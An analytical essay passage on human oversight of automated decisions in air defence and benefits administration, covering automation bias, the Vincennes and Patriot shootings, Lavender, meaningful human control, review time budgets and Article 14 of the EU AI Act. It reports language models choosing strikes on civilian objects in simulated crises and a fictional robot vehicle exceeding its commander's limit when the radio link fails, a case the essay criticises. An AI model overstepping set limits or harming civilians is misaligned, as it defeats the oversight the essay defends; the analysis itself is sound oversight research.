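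Senior authority does not guarantee a sound decision either. The Australian government adopted Robodebt's averaging rule in advance, based on a proposal that left out the legal problem. Deciding early improves a decision only if those who decide have the relevant facts and someone independent can object before the system goes live.

Such objections are harder to raise in the military, because armies usually classify their rules of engagement so that enemies can't exploit the limits. A legislative committee can still examine the numbers in closed session. A benefits office has much less reason for secrecy. It can publish that it treats wrongly stopping a payment as nine times as bad as missing an overpayment, without revealing which records trigger a flag, and claimants can then argue that nine is too low.

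## What human approval achieves under time pressure

Even with carefully set thresholds, organisations usually want a person to approve what the software proposes. Santoro considers this check least reliable where the stakes are highest, while many governments treat it as a main safeguard. The approver should reject the software's wrong outputs more often than its right ones. Someone who approves 95% of both delays decisions without protecting against errors. Rejection rates can be measured, so evidence can settle part of the disagreement.

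### Automation bias and unjustified distrust

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output, for example by firing at an airliner that the classifier has labelled hostile. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Requiring approval guards only against commission errors, because there is nothing to approve when no alarm is raised.

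The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable. In example A, the base-defence system, a crew that distrusts a correct warning may lose the base.

Better software does not necessarily make its output easier for people to check. A crew that has seen a thousand correct labels has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

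### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracks with identification signals, detected the airliner almost immediately. A crew member then reported an identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The crew sent radio warnings, mostly on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor, and got no reply. At 10:24 the ship fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

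The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with the data Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily in a civil air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had told the captain that it was descending and speeding up. The investigators thought the military code probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his equipment aimed at the airport. They attributed much of the other errors to stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously interpreted the data to fit. The Navy estimated that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

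Kahn and colleagues cite the case as one of unjustified distrust, in which the crew rejected the system's correct identification of an airliner. The inquiry supports a slightly weaker description. Aegis held the right data, but the crew had to identify the aircraft from them, and the captain relied on what the crew told him. The error arose from human judgement rather than from the sensor data.

### The Patriot incidents, 2003

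Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire automatically or wait for its crew's approval. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's electronic identification query got no response. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was heading for them and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

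A British board of inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. It also found that if the crew had held their fire instead of approving the system's label, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot units tracked an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to later accounts, the launchers were in automatic mode, so an order to make them ready was enough to start the launch. If so, the crew approved the launch without knowing it.

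The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense against a mass missile attack. In Iraq, however, friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1, so even a very low false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than correct ones.

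*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and established practice favoured the automated settings. Operators relied too heavily on the machine partly because their procedures required it, so telling them to be more sceptical would have achieved little while those procedures remained in place.

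### The reporting on Lavender

The Israeli system Lavender marked people in Gaza as possible targets. In April 2024, +972 and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that it had at one point marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army reportedly authorised wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. According to Amoroso and colleagues, the remaining 10% included people with little or no connection to militant groups.

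According to one source, reviewers used the 20-second check on each name only to confirm that the target was male. If this is accurate, the check could catch women whom the system had marked by mistake, but not men with no link to Hamas. Even careful reviewers would have missed most of the 10%.

One person would need about 206 hours to review 37,000 names at 20 seconds each. Twenty people working ten hours a day could have reviewed every name for 20 minutes and finished in about two months.

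The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, also think the early claim that decisions took seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

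This case therefore rests on conflicting press accounts and an official denial, whereas military inquiries examined the Vincennes and Patriot shootings. Human review is no less important under the explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer, because if commanders accept a lower level of confidence, reviewers have more wrong names to catch.

Amoroso and colleagues suggest several reasons why reviewers might approve too readily. A name on a list is in plain view, while evidence that it doesn't belong there takes effort to find. Subordinates copy superiors who approve quickly. Reviewers also risk personal blame if they overrule the system and turn out to be wrong, but can blame the system if they approve a mistake. These explanations are plausible, but they come from general psychology, not from a study of the people who reviewed Lavender's lists.

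### Experiments with seconds to decide

Accidents show how approval can fail, but not how often. Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

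How often people changed their answer on the AI's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. Few participants were at the top of the scale, though, since only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

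Changing an answer on the AI's advice isn't necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to advice. Among those who had done badly in practice, when following the AI's advice changed whether they were right, people who knew a lot about AI ended up right nearly 70% of the time, compared with only about half the time for people who knew little, which is roughly what someone would achieve by following the advice blindly.

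In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier study who had attended university. They estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

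Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training likely explains the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against 52%. The analysis adjusts for this, but not for everything else that distinguishes people who choose West Point. The time limit also applied to the first identification, so the experiment doesn't test how well cadets approve advice under time pressure.

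Unjustified distrust seemed much more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues classify 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the civilians' as rejections of correct AI advice. These figures are probably too high. Judging by the number of trials, the analysis seems to include every easier trial with AI advice, even those where the AI merely confirmed the person's first answer. If so, someone who was right from the start and had nothing to change would count as rejecting good advice, and someone who made the same mistake as the AI and kept to it would count as resisting bad advice. The 8.3% is therefore better read as how often the AI led cadets into an error than as how often they failed to catch one.

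*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes two other experiments, which varied the time available. In one, by Rieger and Manzey (2022), people screened X-rays of luggage in either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Time pressure affected their performance with and without a decision aid, and they agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. In the other, by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with automated advice, and caught fewer of its errors with 12 seconds than with 25. The crew in example A has 22 seconds, which is between those two limits.

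Salatino and colleagues studied 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators deciding whether to attack. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without AI advice. They attacked 96% of the time when an attack was clearly justified and 2% of the time when it was clearly wrong. In the moral dilemmas, where holding back also put allied troops at risk, they attacked 60% of the time. The researchers report no effect of the AI or the deadline on these rates, and they give no figures on how often participants followed bad advice.

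Participants did feel less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75 without AI to 69 with it, and from 73 to 71 under the shorter deadline. These are small drops in a small sample, and feeling less responsible does not necessarily mean deciding worse. They still matter because the moral case for human approval depends on the approver treating the decision as their own.

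Together, these experiments give fairly good evidence that people accept some wrong advice when they have only seconds to decide, and that shorter deadlines can make this worse. They don't establish an error rate for a trained crew that believes it is under attack.

### Evidence from decisions that take longer

In an office, the person approving a decision can often look up information first. The best evidence that this helps comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, software has given most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, it miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff unknowingly saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and examined what staff had done in 11,802 cases.

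Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those the software had scored too low, but only about 30% of the rest. If staff had simply followed the software, cases with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of investigation, whether or not the score was right. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case much more often for children whose scores had been too low, which suggests that the staff had recognised real risk.

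Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. The software marked the cases it rated riskiest for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those marked by mistake. The difference shows that staff could spot some errors, but they still investigated most of the cases marked by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff had the original call and the county's records, had time to review them, and had learned the job before the software arrived. They could not test these explanations separately. The last explanation should concern any office that relies on experienced staff, because new recruits may never learn to judge a case without the score.

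Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, published in 2022. Participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiments showed no sign of automation bias in that sense. But in the second experiment, the 904 participants followed a negative prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it occurred with human advice too.

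The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, so the result does not establish that civil servants are immune. In example B, the benefits office, selective adherence could leave the overall rate of agreement looking healthy while caseworkers accept doubtful flags mainly against one group.

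More time does not guarantee that people will catch an AI system's errors. In a 2025 experiment, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The doctors had relevant expertise and about 12 minutes per case, but unlike the staff in Allegheny County, they had no separate records to consult.

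Language models that draft military plans could give approvers many errors to catch. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which models chose the actions without human approval. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. Newer models may behave differently, and it is unknown how many of these strikes a staff officer would have stopped.

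### Green's case against relying on oversight

Legal scholars usually propose human oversight as the remedy for a flawed algorithm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

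Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them. Police in London judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Being able to overrule a system is also of little use if people do so in the wrong cases. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores supported release, and often more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

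Green's second objection is that these rules do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of a risk score called COMPAS, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score is useless unless it is allowed to change some sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

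Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the decision to buy and use such software deserved more scrutiny than the officers' failure to correct its mistake. However blame is divided, he is right that the promise that an officer would check each match had helped to justify using such inaccurate software.

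Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the system only after the public had a chance to review this justification and a democratic body had approved it. He does not want algorithms to make these decisions without people.

The Allegheny findings are the most obvious evidence against a sweeping version of Green's first objection, and he cites them himself as an exception. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish tasks whose answer a person could in principle find out now from tasks that require a prediction, which may explain part of the conflict. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend, so overruling the score replaces one guess with another, whereas a caseworker in example B can obtain the wage records. Green's scepticism is therefore better founded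 for predictions than for facts that somebody can check.

Another reply is that correcting errors is only one reason for involving a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others, including respect for the person affected, a justification for the decision, and slowing a process that would otherwise run too fast. A claimant may reasonably want to explain her circumstances to a human even if the human is no more accurate than the software. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but it doesn't support an agency's claim that their involvement protects against errors.

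Later law addresses some of the criticism. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, it also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Awareness may not help much, since Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. He leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. The strongest part of his case is that an agency that relies on human approval should be able to show that its own staff catch errors, because this demand applies however much design can help.

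### How failing approval shows in the data

The most familiar warning sign is that reviewers almost always agree with the system. Guidance from European data protection authorities and Britain's Information Commissioner suggests that if reviewers agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. Green objects that this encourages reviewers to overrule the system more often, which doesn't help if they overrule it in the wrong cases.

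Agreement with the machine is more suspicious the more often the machine is wrong. Example B's software flags 670 files a month for suspected overpayment, 180 of them rightly and 490 wrongly. Suppose that caseworkers in one office confirm 95% of the flags, right or wrong, while those in another confirm 95% of the right flags but only 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Office that approves almost everything | Office that checks |
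|---|---|---|
| Right flags confirmed (of 180) | 171 | 171 |
| Wrong flags confirmed (of 490) | 466 | 49 |
| Agreement with the software | 95% | 33% |
| Confirmed flags that are right | 27% | 78% |

Only 27% of the first office's flags are right, so at 95% agreement it must be accusing hundreds of people who owe nothing. If the software were right 99% of the time, the same 95% would mean that caseworkers were rejecting some correct flags. Comparing the approval rates for right and wrong outputs, as in the Allegheny study, is more informative than any other comparison. If the two rates are equal, the reviewers add nothing, whatever the overall rate.

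An office can make this comparison only if it establishes the facts of each case independently, for example by having a second caseworker investigate a random sample without seeing the software's flag or the first caseworker's finding. It should also compare results between groups of claimants, because an average across all claimants can hide selective adherence.

Very short review times can show that cases were not reviewed individually. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this portrayal. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a figure like that rules out individual review even if we don't know which claims were valid. A long review time proves much less, because the caseworker may have left the file open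 while doing something else.

Review times are most useful alongside a record of what the reviewer opened. If a caseworker in example B confirms an overpayment without opening the wage records, the approval is meaningless, even if it took ten minutes. A sudden fall in review time as the number of flags rises, with no change in the approval rate, suggests that the workload is determining how long reviewers spend on each case.

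The crew in example A may never fire, so its approval rates have to come from exercises in which some of the hostile labels are wrong and the crew doesn't know which.

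## Designing a human role that fits the time available

A crew given ten seconds for a judgement that takes thirty can't judge well, however good its training. Designers therefore need to work out how long a sound judgement takes before they assign it to anyone, and decide what the system does when time runs out. Both tasks depend on what the person is supposed to contribute, which is the central question in the debate over meaningful human control.

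### Tracking and tracing

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons to distinguish real control from perfunctory control, in which someone presses a button without being able to tell whether they should. The phrase soon became central to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but it still has no agreed definition (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). The government experts in those talks now speak of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026).

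The best-known philosophical account comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an act if it came from a way of deciding that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines:

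- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: people can trace what the system does back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

In example A, the base-defence system, the reason for firing is that an aircraft is attacking. If the aircraft turns away and the system still recommends a launch, tracking fails, even if a human makes the final decision. A weapon that reliably stopped whenever its reason to fire disappeared could satisfy tracking without a human operator. Tracing fails if the crew doesn't know which aircraft the classifier confuses and the engineers who do know have no say in where the base uses it. Robodebt failed tracking because it used average income instead of what people had earned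 in each fortnight.

The conditions don't specify how responsive a system has to be, or whose reasons count when designers and commanders disagree. They also refer only to the reasons of those who design and deploy the system, which excludes airline passengers and benefit claimants. Defenders can answer that a commander's *moral* reasons must include the safety of passengers, but then applying the conditions depends mostly on deciding which reasons are relevant. In practice, the time available limits how far either condition can be met. An operator who learns only after the launch that an aircraft was turning away could not have made the system respond to that fact.

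### A design method

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, developed a method for designing this kind of control in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). Their method requires people to make every moral decision, defined as any decision that affects human values, but a machine may carry out one that people made earlier. A guided torpedo, for example, only carries out the decision to sink a particular ship, whereas an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat comes much closer to making the decision itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that experts have to judge where the boundary lies.

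People can exercise control beforehand (prior control) or when the moral problem arises (realtime control). Someone planning a mission has time to think but doesn't know exactly what will happen, while someone watching it has the facts but may have only seconds to act. The best design usually combines the two, so people decide as much as they can in advance and make last-minute corrections.

The method moves back and forth between analysis, design and evaluation:

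1. The team studies the technology and writes scenarios of its use, including ones in which things go wrong. It looks for moments when values conflict and asks who decides then, with what information and under what time pressure.
2. It chooses where the machine may operate and divides the tasks. A surveillance drone, for example, could hand over to its operator whenever civilians appear, or its operator could forbid it beforehand to fly low over civilians.
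3. It tests the design in a laboratory. It asks whether people feel in control, whether they have the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they later consider the team's decisions ethically right.

Van Diggelen and colleagues tried parts of the method with eight soldiers. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where an explosion had occurred, accompanied by a dog-shaped robot. Several wanted meaningful control but did not want to have to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when they couldn't see what it was doing. The researchers then added requirements to limit communication and show the robot's location and activity. The trial was an easy way to discover such requirements, but it had no comparison group and doesn't show that the resulting design leads to better decisions.

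*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) lists four obstacles to real-time control: broken radio links, the need for radio silence, speed, and too many machines for the available people. Prior control avoids these obstacles, but the person in charge has to foresee every morally important situation the machine may meet. If they give the machine a goal instead of exact instructions, they also have to know how it will pursue that goal.

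The paper's example of acceptable prior control is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for a radar with a specified signature for up to two hours and then attacks it. The time limit means the user has to predict only the next two hours, and the weapon is not meant for unpredictable places such as cities. Calling this control acceptable may be too generous, because two hours is long enough for an ambulance to park beside a mobile radar, and a weapon that detects only radar signals would not register the ambulance. But a user who thinks two hours is too long to predict can ask for a weapon with a shorter limit, and a tester can check that limit with a clock.

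People on the same project may not mean the same thing by control. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025) interviewed twelve experts from military, engineering, philosophical and human-factors backgrounds and found both agreement and differences in how the experts understood the term. Teams should write down what they mean by control before they divide the tasks.

### Extended control for decision-support systems

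Amoroso and colleagues argue that human control is not guaranteed just because software only advises and a person formally makes the decision. They propose "extended" meaningful human control for decision-support systems, adapting the ICRC's recommendations on autonomous weapons. Under their proposal, decision-makers must be able to check whether the system's picture of the situation is true, weigh its recommendation, assess the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out bad advice.

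Amoroso and colleagues propose three measures. Designers should build interfaces around the limits of human attention and slow the process down where the stakes are high. Commanders should define who is responsible for what at every stage. Training should make operators sceptical of the system's output, as well as familiar with its procedures. They would like a treaty to require all this or, failing that, national doctrine and military manuals.

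They don't test the measures or say how much time the required judgement takes. Their list still helps estimate that time, because a realistic estimate has to cover every item on it. Twenty seconds may be enough to read a name and confirm that the target is male, but not to check whether the intelligence behind the name is accurate or who else is in the building.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with command. They argue that continuous supervision depends on radio links an enemy can jam, and that it gives up the speed armies buy autonomous systems for. Their model is mission command, a practice with Prussian roots that most Western armies claim to follow. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result they want and the limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. In "meaningful human command", the subordinate can be a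 machine. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed written directives for autonomous systems, modelled on the documents in which patients state in advance what treatment they want.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and orders the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour on its own. The commander learns of it partway through and approves.

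Hepworth and colleagues regard this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. It was probably the right choice for the patient. But the 5% limit no longer held when nobody could be asked, which is when a limit matters most. If a weapon treated its limits the same way, it might attack something outside its permitted area because the mission seemed to require it. A commander should therefore specify in advance which limits the machine may exceed when the link fails, and by how much, and which it may never exceed.

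Command and control also overlap, because giving a machine a purpose and limits is a form of prior control. The commander still has to predict how the machine will interpret them. A human subordinate usually understands why a limit exists and can refuse an unlawful order. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot return a commander's trust, and they report no experiment in which a machine reliably interprets a commander's intent. Their proposal is reasonable for evacuation or mapping, where people can tolerate some improvisation. It is much weaker for attacks, unless designers make the most important limits hard constraints.

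### Calculating the time budget

The number of cases one person can judge is the time budget (the time left for human judgement) divided by the time one careful check takes, rounded down.

In example A, the budget is 22 seconds. Suppose a careful check takes 10 seconds, enough to compare the aircraft's track with the air corridor and flight plans and to listen for a reply on the radio. One operator can then judge two aircraft. If three appear at once, the third gets no check in time:

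| Seconds after detection | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–12 | The system classifies all three aircraft |
| 12–22 | The operator checks the first |
| 22–32 | The operator checks the second |
| 32–42 | The operator would check the third, but must approve any launch by second 34 |

Even two aircraft leave little margin, because an operator who takes 2 seconds to switch between them uses up the last of the 22 seconds. The first pilot may also answer the radio warning at the 30-second mark, while the operator is busy with the other aircraft. The system should therefore alert the operator to any reply and let them withdraw an approval until the missile launches.

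A second operator would raise the capacity to four aircraft. With only one operator, a third check requires 8 more seconds. To gain that time at an aircraft speed of 250 metres per second, roughly an airliner's cruising speed, the radar would have to detect the aircraft 2 kilometres further away. Faster classification could also save the time, but might reduce accuracy.

Until the base has one of these, it needs a fallback, a rule for what the system does when no human has made a judgement in time. In peacetime, when a hostile label is correct only about half the time, the system should hold fire on the third aircraft and sound the alarm so that people can take shelter. The fallback also determines which aircraft the operator should check first. If the system holds fire on unchecked aircraft, the operator should start with the most likely attackers. If it fired on unchecked aircraft automatically,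 the operator would need to start with the doubtful ones, because those are the most likely to be airliners.

In example B, the benefits office, checking 670 flags at 20 minutes each takes about 223 hours a month. If a caseworker has 120 hours a month for this work, the office needs two caseworkers. One caseworker would have less than 11 minutes for each file, so it would be better to keep the 20 minutes and check only 360 files. As a fallback, the office continues to pay claimants whose files nobody has checked. If it chose files at random, the 310 unchecked files would contain about 83 overpayments. Starting with the highest risk scores should reduce that number.

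### Interface and workflow measures

Even people who have enough time to judge a system's recommendation well may accept it uncritically. Designers can reduce this risk in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

One option is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar designs with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked. With these designs, participants accepted wrong advice less often than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately, but they liked the most effective designs least. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, some people still switched to wrong advice after answering first.

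The operator in example A could form a first impression during the 12 seconds of classification, without using any of the 22 seconds. In example B, a caseworker knows that the software flagged the file, but the office can hide the software's estimate of the overpayment until the caseworker has calculated the person's income.

Showing evidence beside a recommendation helps only if the evidence can contradict it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. If a system labels an aircraft hostile, a reason such as "flight profile matches an attacker" mainly makes the label more persuasive, whereas a large arrow showing that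 the aircraft is climbing lets the crew check the label. After the Vincennes disaster, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the Navy look into displaying whether a contact was ascending or descending.

Forced pauses are suitable when the organisation itself has created the time pressure. In example A, adding 3 seconds to each check would cut the operator's capacity from two aircraft to one. An office has time for a pause, but staff may just wait for the timer to run out. Example B's software could instead prevent the caseworker from recording a debt until they have opened the wage records and entered the income for each fortnight, which is harder to do without reading the records.

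With escalation, the system passes doubtful or especially serious cases to someone with more time or authority. Evidence from medicine is promising. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built software that decides when to rely on a diagnostic AI and when to leave a case to doctors. Compared with the usual review by two readers, it reduced false alarms by 25% on past British breast-screening data without missing more cancers. But escalation based on the machine's confidence won't catch errors it makes with high confidence. Escalation can also make the machine harder to correct, as it did in Allegheny County, where staff needed a supervisor's permission to drop cases that the software had marked. An office should require extra approval for the more harmful step, such as stopping a payment.

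A second reviewer adds less than people expect if both reviewers rely on the same output. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that two-person crews in simulated flights followed wrong automated instructions as often as people working alone. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the software's estimate or the first finding. For example, if an office's caseworkers confirmed 171 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, reviewing all 220 again would take about 73 hours. If the second reviewers independently made errors at the same rates as the first, they would confirm only about 5 of the 49 wrong findings, but they would also overturn about 9 of the 171 correct ones.

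A stop control works only if someone notices that they should use it. In 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half hour. Stopping the system must also leave things in a safe state. Halting the benefits software does no immediate harm, but switching off the base's defences during an attack might.

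Finally, designers can prevent the software's outputs from taking effect automatically. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose an architecture in which models produce structured analysis but never commands, and only authorised people can act on that analysis. They are mainly concerned about dependence on AI suppliers, and their argument is conceptual, without experiments. Two earlier failures support requiring a person to act. Accounts of the Patriot launch at an American jet suggest that making the launchers ready was enough to fire, and Robodebt could raise a debt without anyone investigating. In example B, the payment system could accept only deductions entered through a caseworker's login. This prevents outputs from taking effect by accident, but a caseworker can still approve all of them.

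### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act legally requires several of these measures for high-risk systems, which will include example B once the postponed rules apply. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

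The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

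Article 14 also requires two people to check biometric matches. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a mistake in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider might comply by delivering software with clear explanations and an override button, even if the office using it allows only two minutes per file. Article 26, however, requires the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would be hard to argue that someone with two minutes for a 20-minute check has the necessary support, but the Act leaves that to regulators or courts. An office can avoid the uncertainty by writing the 20 minutes into its own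 requirements.

### Moral skill and training

People who only approve a machine's decisions may lose the ability to make such decisions themselves. In 2015, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that moral skills, like other skills, depend on practice, and that automation can take away opportunities to practice them. An officer who has never had to decide whether to hold fire can't be expected to decide well when the system fails.

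Evidence that using AI erodes moral skill is thin, and the closest evidence concerns technical skill. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found a potentially precancerous growth in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the clinics introduced it. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Spotting a growth also differs from making a moral judgment about someone's life.

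In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) see trained judgement as part of the answer to systems that nobody fully understands. They draw on the Aristotelian idea that a person of good character sees what a situation requires without applying a formula. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason to spare him. They think this sensitivity can't be written down as rules, because if it could, designers would already have programmed it. They also describe judgement as a finite resource, which suggests that organisations should reserve it for the cases that need it most.

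This is a good reason to choose and train people carefully, but it does little to justify trusting them to act in time, however short the deadline. Wood and Rebera themselves note that a person in or on the loop may not be able to intervene. They also want to base training on values that nobody can quantify, which makes it difficult to tell whether the training worked.

More specific training has measurable but limited effects. In Skitka's study, people taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but they did not miss fewer events when the automation gave no warning. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found that people who had experienced automation failures in training checked the system more thoroughly afterwards. Crews should therefore practise with systems that sometimes fail.

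Caseworkers should also practise without the software. In example B, handling 5% of the flagged files with no help from the software beyond the initial selection would take about 11 hours a month, which are already included in the 223 hours. New recruits could work this way for their first months, so that they learn to assess claims before learning to assess the software.

### When no human role fits

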